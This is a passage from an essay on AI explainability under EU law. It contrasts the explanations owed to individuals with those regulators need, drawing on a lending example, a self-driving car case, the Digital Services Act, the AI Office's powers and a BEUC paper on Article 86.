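A customer can have little use for a global explanation that a regulator badly needs. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of applicants from one district and 20% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Each refused applicant sees only their own refusal, perhaps with a sensible reason. The difference between the districts appears only when someone compares many cases, and privacy law rightly stops applicants from reading one another's files. An authority could make this comparison under the Court of Justice's solution for CK, which lets the authority see information that she is not allowed to see.

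Institutions can also cope with more detail. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. Crash investigators need a detailed record of every part of the car's decision-making, which would overwhelm the driver. Beaudouin and colleagues think a serious lawsuit or accident investigation may justify disclosing even source code and training data, which are little use to most other people.

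EU law already makes this distinction. Under the Digital Services Act, ordinary users get the main parameters, but regulators can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. The July regulation lets the AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the AI Act, order companies to explain the AI systems it supervises and give it access to them. Access matters because a company's explanation can be misleading, as the rules for the bail model were. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts, and companies that give it misleading information risk a fine. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents in both "accessible language" and machine-readable form, so their staff can read a summary and use software to search the rest.

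People still need individual explanations under this kind of oversight, because regulators often learn of problems from complaints. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Institutions can also be slow. CK won in court in 2019, but the case about enforcing that ruling was still going on in 2025.
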